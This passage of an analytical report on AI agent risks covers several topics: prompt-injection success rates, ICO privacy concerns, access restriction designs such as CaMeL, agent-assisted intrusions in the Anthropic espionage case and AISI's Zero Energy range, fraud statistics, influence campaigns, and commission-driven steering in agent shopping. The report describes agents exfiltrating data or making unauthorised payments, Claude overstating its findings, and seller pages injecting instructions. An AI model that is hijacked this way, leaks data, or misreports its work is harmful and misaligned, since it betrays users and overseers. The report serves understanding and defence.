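| Same | 200 | None beyond the model | 78.6% |
| Same | 200 | Safeguards on | 57.1% |
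| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark (September 2026) | 15 | General classifiers, none specific to injection | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, same benchmark | 15 | Same | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark (September 2026) | 15 | Not stated | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, same benchmark | 15 | Safeguards on | 8.5% |

The tests in the table differ too much for their results to be read as a single downward trend. Even results on one benchmark can shift as it is updated. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on an earlier version of Gray Swan's test, but the same model scored 4.8% on the September version, which has more scenarios and attacks. Comparisons within one test are more reliable. Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5, which scored 6.5%, and Astra improved on Sol. The newest models from these two laboratories seem much harder to hijack, but most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's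 comparison still had rates between 24% and 53%.

The number of attempts matters as much as the model. Against Opus 4.6, at least one of 200 attack attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 24 attempts would almost always be enough, so some scenarios must be much more resistant than others. In a coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without safeguards. A deployer would need to know which scenarios its own system resembles.

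Even a very low measured rate can leave some risk. No attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios, but even if these were a random sample of real attacks, which they aren't, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with that result. Fable 5.1's rate for a single attempt was 0.1%, but at that rate an e-mail sent to a thousand inboxes would hijack about one agent. Unlike ordinary errors, attacks can also become more effective with practice, because attackers can keep the texts that work and discard the rest.

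### When nobody is attacking

Agents can leak data without any help from an attacker. The DRCF gives the example of an inbox agent that accidentally shares credentials or confidential e-mails. OpenAI tested for such failures in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, where every task had a safe solution. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of data exfiltration was 14.1%, and Astra's was 4.3%. When the models were told to ask the user before consequential actions, Sol's rate fell to 8.8%, but Astra's stayed about the same, at 4.5%. Both models made fewer unauthorised payments under these instructions. One possible reason is that an agent can more easily recognise the need to ask about a payment than about an ordinary message with the wrong attachment. The tests were deliberately difficult, so these aren't rates for everyday work.

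The ICO is also concerned about what happens to personal data when an agent does exactly what its deployer wanted. Its January 2026 report includes a *Tech futures* summary and a chapter on risks, *Data protection and privacy risks*. The report reflects early thinking and, as the law blog Inside Privacy notes, is neither guidance nor a statement of formal expectations.

UK data protection law requires an organisation to specify why it uses personal data (purpose limitation) and to use no more than that purpose needs (data minimisation). Both rules are hard to apply to an agent that works out its own steps. A retailer that uses an agent as a customer assistant may be tempted to declare a purpose broad enough to cover anything the assistant might do. To replace a faulty kettle, the assistant needs the record of only one order, but it can see the customer's whole purchase history. It might also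 infer from repeated purchases of glucose test strips that the customer has diabetes, and the law gives health data extra protection. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later.

The accuracy principle requires organisations to correct wrong personal data promptly. In the ICO's example, a lettings company's AI agent judges a prospective tenant unreliable because of an incorrect record. If the agent has gathered data from many sources and drawn further inferences, the company may struggle to find the original error, let alone everything that depends on it.

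When an automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the organisation must tell people about it, let them contest it and let them ask for a human to intervene. Refusing someone credit would qualify, but refusing a refund for a kettle probably wouldn't.

The ICO says that agents are not legal persons and that organisations remain responsible for what they do with personal data. It is harder to say which organisation is responsible. The law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. If the retailer's assistant gives an address to a courier's agent, which passes it to an insurer's agent, each company's role depends on whether it decided why and how to use the address. The customer may not know that the insurer has the address, and so wouldn't know to ask the insurer to delete it.

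Which of these problems does the ICO consider new? The ICO lists eight "novel" risks:

- unclear controller and processor roles along the supply chain
- more automated decisions, as agents take over more complex tasks
- purposes that are too broad
- use of more data than the task needs
- unintended use or inference of sensitive data
- complexity that makes it harder for people to understand the processing and exercise their rights
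- new security threats
- personal assistants that concentrate information about a person in one place

Inaccuracy isn't on the list. The ICO treats hallucination as a known problem that agents could make much worse through cascading errors. It also expects existing accountability and security problems to get worse when agents interact with each other.

The line between new and amplified risks is blurry. Organisations could already define a chatbot's purpose too broadly or collect too much data for it, and "more automated decisions" describes an increase in something that already happens. If a new risk is one that has no chatbot counterpart, the best candidates are agents that seek out personal data nobody told them to collect and chains of agents that pass data between companies. The ICO gives legal analysis and examples but doesn't measure how often either happens.

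### Would less access solve it?

The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving agents only the access their tasks need and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive work. The software should check permissions at every action, not just once at the start. Designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval, and an agent shouldn't be able to widen its own permissions or edit its logs. Organisations should start with small deployments and expand them as evidence accumulates. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest that, before automating a repetitive task, organisations ask whether it could be simplified or dropped.

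For some jobs, an agent can work almost as well with narrow access. The retail assistant can do its work if it sees only the orders of the customer it is talking to and can send refunds only to the original payment card. A hijacker then couldn't read other customers' records or collect the money. But the DRCF's imaginary assistant also arranges credit and insurance, and a strict reading of the agencies' advice would exclude those tasks.

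The inbox agent is a harder case. David C recommends that while a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. After reading a stranger's newsletter, the agent could no longer search the mailbox or send anything from it. This would stop the attack, but also stop the agent from answering a new customer's enquiry with last month's price list. The agent could draft the reply for the manager to send, which would save most of the typing but bring back the problem of people approving things without reading them.

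A more selective design preserves more of an agent's usefulness. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built CaMeL, in which one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan for it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks transfers that the security policy forbids. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks with these protections, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The drop is modest, but the tasks were much simpler than those companies now give to agents, and someone has to write the policies.

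Neither approach prevents harm that stays within the permissions an agent needs. An agent that sorts e-mail must be able to mark messages as read, and the attack on the contract deadline required only that permission. EchoLeak didn't need permission to send e-mail. Narrow access limits the damage from a hijacking but doesn't make the model harder to fool.

Restricting an agent's access reduces its usefulness most when its selling point is the range of tasks it can handle. Some of the organisations that the ICO consulted objected that agents without enough data and tools could do much less, and some preferred to grant wide access from the start because context improves the results. The Five Eyes guidance contains no estimate of this loss. Meanwhile, the market is moving away from restricted access. In September 2026, OpenAI added a safety appendix for "dots", always-on agents that it describes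 as "built to handle everything".

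## How much do agents help people who intend harm?

Prompt injection lets an attacker misuse somebody else's agent. Attackers can also run their own agents, and then the usual safeguards do very little. Asking the user to approve each step, for example, is useless when the user intends the harm.

An agent can help such a person in three ways:

- Skill: someone can do a thing that was previously beyond them, such as breaking into a company network without knowing how to program.
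- Scale: someone who already has the skill can do more with it, such as spying on 30 organisations with a team that used to manage three.
- Cost: each attempt becomes cheaper, so attempts that will probably fail become worth making.

Agents can give more people the skill to offend, let each offender reach more victims, and make more targets worth attacking by lowering the cost of an attack. In an invented example, an attack on a small firm succeeds one time in 50 and brings in £2,000 when it does, so the average attempt earns £40. A criminal who has to spend £300 worth of time on each attempt won't bother with small firms. If an agent cuts that cost to £5, every small firm becomes worth attacking, even though the chance of success is still 2%.

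Evidence that agents help in one way doesn't show that they help in another. For example, a professional group's success with an agent doesn't show what a beginner could do with it.

### A spy group with an agent

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a real attack. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code to break into computer systems. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

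Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and lied to the model about what the work was for. After that, they mainly stepped in at a few points to decide whether to move from looking at a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to get further in, and which data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

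If people supply 10–20% of the effort, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. The timed example suggests a factor of more than 20, but it leaves out the work of setting up the system and checking its results. People had to check the results because Claude often overstated its findings, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers these hallucinations an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This is one of the few cases where an agent's unreliability makes other people safer, and that protection will shrink as models improve.

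The intrusions were real, so they are evidence of actual harm, and Claude mostly helped the group work at a larger scale. The group was already professional and well funded, and it relied on standard open-source security tools. Anthropic adds that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks like this, but the campaign can't show that, or how many of the intrusions the group would have managed without Claude. The 80–90% figure is uncertain too, because Anthropic inferred it from the volume and timing of requests to Claude and couldn't see what the operators did elsewhere.

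### Could a beginner do it?

RAND, a US research organisation, has come closest to a before-and-after comparison. In its first study, people had up to eight hours to try to solve hacking exercises with the help of chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost no one solved the harder exercises, even among participants with some security background.

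In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same exercises to Claude Code, running models publicly available in April 2026. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck.

This is a large change in eight months, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting the model act. The second study used newer models and replaced the chatbot with an agent, and either could explain much of the improvement. It also included no novices, though Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could get the same result. That is plausible because the prompts were so simple. The exercises had no defenders. The study shows that an agent can supply a skill in a test,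 but not how many people who lack that skill would want to use it for a crime.

### The UK's network tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses harder tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent has to attack from start to finish. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, which was modelled on a small and weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months building a much more secure range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy imitates a firm that produces sensitive commercial research, and AISI deliberately left no way in.

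AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models also did some original security research, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges.

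Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Nobody was defending the network during the test. A configuration error also gave the agents more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* adds that the range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users.

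The safeguards probably matter a good deal for ordinary customers. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to talk it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for Sol. An attacker can try again after a refusal, but each try gives the company another chance to notice and close the account.

The absence of defenders may matter even more. In September the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on separate hacking skills. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for Sol, but only 52% on evading detection, barely above Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The same model succeeded in every completed run of AISI's test, so the two organisations' targets or setups must have differed in important ways. The extra starting access is one possible explanation.

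Twelve successes in twelve attempts are consistent with any true success rate above about 78% on this network, but the test covered only one network. The NCSC warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. However, it considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some of the UK's corporate networks, especially those that lack basic protections.

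The $168 covers the use of the model but not the work of building the system around it. It is still probably much less than a skilled human would charge for 15 hours. The test is therefore mainly evidence of lower cost, but also of skill, because the agents needed no help. Prices can fall a lot further with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company monitoring them. According to AISI figures reported by The Decoder, an attempt of fixed length on the easier April range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model that is cheap per attempt may still cost more per success if it seldom succeeds. The NCSC expects open models to reach roughly the level of the December results during 2027.

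### Attacks outside the laboratory

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers use agent software that developers built for authorised security testing. It works faster than human attackers, searches more thoroughly and costs little to run. But it exploits only familiar weaknesses and is easy to detect, and standard security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks the NCSC knows about.

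One victim was the European Commission, which noticed the first signs of an attack on 22 October. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. Some of the disruption occurred because the Commission took several services offline to protect them. It initially found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data. Five days after the Commission publicly confirmed the attack, *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the attack had exposed the names and e-mail addresses of users of EU Academy, the Commission's training site.

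The FBI had warned about the same tool a week before the Commission confirmed the attack. In some intrusions, the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

These cases show harm, but they suggest that agents help attackers more with scale and cost than with skill. The NCSC says the tools do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do. Shaun Williams of the security company SentinelOne thinks they also reduce the skill an attacker needs. To settle this, investigators would have to know who the attackers were and what they could do before using the tools, and they often don't.

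"A marked rise" also gives no number. As recently as 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were finding far more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Both observations can be true, because some attackers may have switched to agents for work they were already doing, which would make the AI-assisted share of attacks grow much faster than the total.

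### Do defenders gain as much?

Agents that find weaknesses for attackers can also find them for a system's owners. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. He credited AI with speeding up both finding and fixing them. AISI spent two weeks using leading models to look for faults in a test version of its research platform. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

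These benefits are real, though attacks that didn't happen are hard to count. The benefits are also uneven, because a software maker can publish a fix within days, but it protects a hospital or a small firm only after somebody there installs it. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders in the short term (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely because autonomous defensive systems aren't mature enough to rely on. One reason is surely that mistakes can do defenders more harm. An attacker whose agent runs the wrong command wastes a few dollars, while a company defending itself may lose its own database, as PocketOS did. Defenders therefore have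 to keep people in the loop at the points where attackers can remove them.

This imbalance doesn't have to last. Owners know their own systems, can test them before anyone attacks and can scan them all cheaply. The strongest closed models also have safeguards that hinder attackers but need not hinder trusted defenders. If the best open models stay several months behind the closed ones, defenders have that long to find the weaknesses first.

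### Fraud: what the loss figures can't separate

An agent could plausibly give a fraudster all three kinds of help. It can write fluently in a language the fraudster doesn't speak, keep up conversations with hundreds of victims, and contact each one for almost nothing. Romance and investment scams seem the most exposed, because winning a victim's trust may take weeks of work, which has been expensive.

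In its report for 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) began separately counting complaints that mention AI. The table combines figures from PPC Land, IC3 and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and includes shares and averages calculated from them.

| IC3 figures for 2025 | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
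| Number of complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Reported losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud losses | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Average loss per complaint | $20,700 | $39,900 | |

The average loss is nearly twice as high when the complaint mentions AI, but this doesn't show that AI makes fraud more profitable. Investment scams account for about 71% of the losses linked to AI, compared with 41% of all losses, and their victims tend to lose a lot whether or not the criminals use AI.

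According to Shadow AI Watch, the FBI told The Register that it identifies these cases from complainants' statements and keywords, and that the true number could be higher. Victims who never realise that a voice was synthetic won't mention AI. But somebody who lost money to a fake "AI trading" scheme probably would mention it, even if the criminals used no AI, which could inflate the count. The keywords also don't distinguish an agent that ran a whole conversation from a chatbot that corrected the spelling.

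The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, a trade body for banks, describes fraud as increasingly sophisticated and internationally coordinated. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* summarises the results for 2025. Total losses rose by 4%, and the number of cases rose by 11% to more than four million. Losses from payments that victims were deceived into making rose by 19% to £576.4 million, and investment fraud losses rose by 40% to a record £221.5 million. Losses from payments that victims had not authorised fell by 5%.

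Tennant, in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*, attributes much of the growth to AI. The pattern is consistent with that, since language models are good at persuasion, and the frauds that depend on persuasion grew while the others shrank. Cases also increased while total losses rose only slightly, so the average loss per case fell by about 6%, as one would expect if attempts had become cheaper. But better bank security would push criminals from unauthorised payments to persuasion even without AI, and the average loss would also fall if banks stopped frauds sooner. We can't determine from these totals which explanation is right.

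The official figures show that a great deal of fraud occurs and that some victims believe AI played a part, but they can't isolate the effect of AI, let alone of agents. They also cover 2025, when RAND's participants were getting little help from their chatbots, and so predate the agents that did much better, which came out in 2026.

### Influence campaigns: plenty to say, and to whom?

An influence campaign is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts belonging to two such campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) describes how each combined ChatGPT with older methods.

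The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, and its local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread so widely that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished under those names, in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

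In this case, AI helped experienced operators produce more material at a lower cost. An office with real staff got the material noticed, as did editors who accepted articles from people who didn't exist. The comments had no such route to readers and mostly went unnoticed. The campaigns were real, but official denials and publication counts measure reach, and nobody knows how many minds the campaigns changed. The account is also about a chatbot, so it offers little evidence on what an agent would add if it could open accounts, post and respond to readers by itself.

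Experiments have measured AI's effect on opinion directly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Expert persuasion used to be scarce, but a model can supply it to anyone, in any number of conversations at once. It can therefore help people who intend harm persuade more skillfully, at larger scale and at lower cost, although the participants in this study had agreed to take part.

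*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

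The two studies fit together fairly well. AI is very persuasive when people discuss a subject with it, and much less so when it slips arguments into conversations about other things. A covert campaign would need to reach 21 times as many people as open conversations to produce the same total shift. That is a serious problem for most propagandists, because they have no audience willing to discuss politics with their chatbot. But the company behind a popular assistant already has an audience, and a shift of even 1 point across tens of millions of users could matter in a close vote. One experiment on one policy also can't establish that the covert effect would be equally small on a subject people know nothing about, where they may be less resistant.

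### What else an attacker needs

A sceptic can argue from these cases that a lack of skill seldom held attackers back. An intruder also needs a way into the network, a fraudster needs to launder the money, and a propagandist needs an audience. If an agent supplies only the skill, the other requirements will limit the harm.

The argument has some simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose the agent speeds up a share s of the attacker's work by a factor of k and leaves the rest alone. The number of operations the attacker can complete then grows by a factor of

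1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

An extortionist might spend 40% of the time on each job breaking in and 60% negotiating and laundering the payment (again, the numbers are invented). An agent that makes the break-in ten times faster would let the extortionist do only 56% more jobs in the same time. Even if breaking in took no time, the increase would be 67%.

How well this holds depends on the crime. It holds best for influence operations, where the Iranian comments and the 1-point result both suggest that getting people's attention is harder than producing text. The evidence for fraud is mixed. The need to launder money constrains fraud but hasn't kept it small. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 72% of investment fraud incidents in the FBI's data involved cryptocurrency, with losses of $7.2 billion. Criminals can evidently move billions already. It may be better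 to intervene where criminals reach victims, since most of the British cases in which victims sent the money themselves began online or over phone networks, and the companies that run those services can block accounts and calls.

For intrusion, access and skill are hard to separate because much of the skill is finding a way in. A good starting position helps, as with the extra access AISI's agents received by mistake, but those agents found the rest of the path themselves. An agent could also speed up the remaining 60% of the extortionist's work, for instance by handling the negotiations, in which case the limit in the example would no longer hold.

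Some attackers need very little beyond the break-in. Spies want the data and have no money to launder. Someone who wants only to cause disruption doesn't need to stay hidden. When the Commission confirmed the October attack, its payroll and medical reimbursements had been out of order for more than ten days, but it knew of no ransom demand.

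## How can an agent work against the person it serves?

An agent can also harm its own user when no hacker or fraudster is involved. The company that runs the agent may earn money from sellers, the agent may do more in one go than the user realised, and sellers will try to influence what it picks.

Suppose a customer pays £38 a month for broadband and tells a personal agent to find a cheaper deal of the same speed and switch to it. The agent finds two suitable offers, both on two-year contracts. One costs £31 a month, and its provider pays the agent's owner £60 for each new customer. The other costs £27 and pays the owner nothing. (All the numbers are invented.)

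### Four ways to get a worse broadband deal

If the commission leads the agent to choose the £31 offer, the customer pays £96 more over two years than necessary. The customer probably won't notice, because the switch still saves £168 compared with the old contract. Even a rule that ranks partners first only when offers are close would be enough to cause this. The DRCF mentions undisclosed partnerships and advertising as possible influences on an agent's behaviour.

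Steering is an older harm that agents amplify. In 2019 the CMA got six hotel booking sites to make clear when commission affected their rankings. A visitor to such a site could still scroll down to a cheaper room, but the broadband customer may see only the agent's choice. The chatbot that covertly argued with its users for eight weeks hardly changed their opinions, but an agent that signs the contract itself can steer a customer without persuading them.

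After a single "yes", the agent might send the customer's details to the new provider, agree to a credit check, accept the terms, set up the payments and cancel the old service. The DRCF calls this the bundling of actions. On a website these would be separate steps, and at any of them the customer might notice that the price goes up every April. Bundling is only possible when the customer delegates these actions, because a chatbot can recommend a contract but can't accept one.

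A customer who is pleased with the new deal may never compare broadband prices again. The DRCF calls this "choice outsourcing" and worries that firms will compete to be picked by the assistant instead of offering the best product or price. People already do something similar when they click on the first search result, but they need an agent to hand over the whole decision. One customer who stops shopping around makes little difference, but if most customers stop, the £27 provider gains nothing from being cheapest unless the agents select for low prices.

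Finally, providers can design offers to attract agents. A provider might put its low monthly price where software will find it and the set-up fee in a separate document that agents seldom open. Businesses have similarly tuned their pages for search engines for decades, but a page that misleads an agent can look normal to a customer who checks it. If the page also contains hidden instructions to choose that provider, those instructions are a prompt injection.

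### What happens when agents go shopping?

The most detailed experiment, mainly from Microsoft, is *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. A customer might want particular Mexican dishes from a restaurant with live music. The customer's agent searches, questions the businesses, receives offers and pays. Other customers were looking for building contractors. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all synthetic.

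The researchers scored each purchase as

customer's benefit = value × fit − price

The value is twice the average price of the items. Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, so a cheap meal without the required live music counts as a loss of everything the customer paid.

| What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Search results shown to the agent, 100 instead of 3 | Total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 |
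| Position of identical businesses in a list of three | Leading models chose almost evenly; the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches |
| Order in which offers arrived | Agents took the first offer 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and market |
| False or manipulative claims in a seller's description | Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected; prompt injections often redirected all payments with GPT-4o and two small open models |

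Every model preferred the first offer, which is the most striking result. Bansal and colleagues report that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although in the contractor market GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of only 4.5. A market of such buyers would reward fast replies more than good prices. But if the offers in this test were identical, as the businesses in the position test were, taking the first one cost the customer nothing. The harm depends on whether agents would also ignore a better offer that came slightly later. Bansal and colleagues think they would. The losses with longer search results are consistent with that, but agents contacting the wrong businesses could also have caused them.

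Sellers tried fake Michelin and organic credentials, made-up customer reviews, and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. The strongest prompt injection was disguised as an emergency message saying that competitors were under investigation. The leading models mostly resisted the ordinary sales tricks, but the two small open models fell for fake credentials and popularity claims as well as the injections. Customers who don't know which model a shopping service uses can't tell how easily sellers can fool it.

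These are 2025 models with simple scaffolding, and newer ones may well do better. A deployer could also fix part of the problem without a new model by making the software wait for three offers before the agent can pay. The experiment's larger limitation is that every buying agent had honest instructions to get its customer the best deal. The results therefore show how agents make mistakes and how sellers can exploit them, but not how often the company behind an agent steers its users.

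In the 2025 paper *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Amine Allouah and colleagues let agents choose products on a mock shopping site. Their choices were concentrated on a few products, and an update to the model could reshuffle the sellers' market shares. The agents were also less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose those the platform endorsed. Sponsored labels, which warn people about advertising, seem to work on agents too, but a platform could use its endorsements to steer other companies' agents without paying those companies.

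In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had agents haggle with each other. Some models got their users much better deals than others did, and some agents spent more than their budget. If better models cost more, people with less money might pay higher prices for what their agents buy.

### A price for each customer

To shop well for someone, an agent needs to know their budget, deadlines and habits, but a seller can use the same information to work out how much that person would pay. If the broadband agent accidentally reveals to a provider's sales agent that the customer now pays £38 and must switch by Friday, the sales agent might offer £36 instead of £27.

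Personalisation can also lead to unfair treatment of whole groups, even when no one intends it. In 2015 the news organisation ProPublica found that the Princeton Review, a US tutoring company, charged different prices for the same online course depending on the customer's area. The company did not set prices by ethnicity, but Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to be offered a higher price. An agent can use far more information about a customer than their postcode.

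Refusals may be harder to notice than high prices. A lender's agent might decline to make an offer because the customer lives in an area where many people miss payments. If the customer's agent reports only the offers it received, the customer won't learn about the refusal and so can't challenge it.

For agents in particular, much of the discussion is about what could happen. The DRCF warns that personalised systems could discriminate in prices, access or opportunities, but it relies on research into marketing. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets* lists "personalised pricing exploitation" among the concerns about agents but doesn't measure it. Bansal and colleagues didn't test whether sellers' agents treated some customers worse than others.

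*What's in a Name?*, a 2024 study by Alejandro Salinas, Amit Haim and Julian Nyarko, tested the advice language models give about named people, such as what to offer in a negotiation over a car. The advice was systematically worse for names associated with women and racial minorities, and worst for names associated with Black women. An agent that acted on such advice would put it straight into a bid, which the user might never see. Including a relevant number in the request counteracted the bias, so an agent that looks up the going price first may be fairer. But the study tested chatbots giving advice, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be when an agent makes a purchase.

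(Sellers' pricing agents could also push up prices together, but that problem comes from how they interact and not from what they know about a customer.)

### Who answers for a wrong statement or a bad purchase?

The best-known case about a chatbot's statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

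Air Canada argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this argument in February 2024. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate. The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

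Some organisations that responded to the DRCF cited this Canadian small-claims case when discussing errors that cascade between agents, but it involved only one chatbot, which gave one wrong answer that a person relied on. Although the decision doesn't bind British courts, it is a useful baseline because the facts were simple. The airline ran the chatbot, the false statement was about the airline's own fares, and the customer made the purchase.

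The UK's consumer regulator, the CMA, takes a similar view. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), states that a business is responsible for what its agent does, just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may also have to compensate customers. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out, but the laws behind it are.

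In one of the CMA's examples, which is close to the broadband switch, a comparison service uses an agent to find the cheapest deals that match a customer's preferences. The service should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. The broadband agent's owner would therefore have to disclose its arrangement with the £31 provider. But the example covers an agent that recommends deals, and disclosure does little good if the customer first sees it after the agent has signed the contract.

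Liability is less clear when a customer's own agent buys the wrong thing. The seller will say that the customer authorised the purchase. The customer will blame the company that supplied the agent, and that company may blame a misleading page on the seller's site. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* treats as an open question whether an AI agent is legally an "agent", since it has no legal personality. CMS's *AI shopping agents* describes how UK consumer law applies as "uncertain and untested".

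In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a case about simpler software, Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld trades that two computer programs had made at absurd prices. The court looked at the programmer's state of mind to decide what a party knew. That works for a program that always follows fixed rules, but the developers of a shopping agent don't know which broadband contract it will choose.

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026. The CMA (2026) said that day that suppliers must explain an agent's risks and limitations and let users easily control its access and autonomy. It added that the terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had already made its terms fairer after talking to the CMA, which will keep reviewing how Muse works in practice. The DRCF's members had prepared for such launches with a joint statement in October,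 *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). The FCA has also issued expectations on transparency, as O’Hanlon reported in *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations* (2026).

The CMA also advises users to check their settings regularly and consider starting with the most limited mode. This is sensible, but it adds some work for people who use an agent to reduce theirs.

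### When is a flawed agent still worth using?

Many people never shop around. In 2018 the charity Citizens Advice estimated that loyal customers in five UK markets, including broadband, were overpaying by about £4 billion a year. An agent could compare total prices including fees, watch for better deals, fill in forms and track cancellation deadlines. The DRCF expects these services to be particularly helpful to disabled people and people with limited English, because an agent can read a page aloud, translate it or simplify the steps.

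The experiment partly supports these hopes. Even with an imperfect search, the leading models in *Magentic Marketplace* got better results than someone who bought the cheapest matching menu without knowing the amenities. When the search always returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

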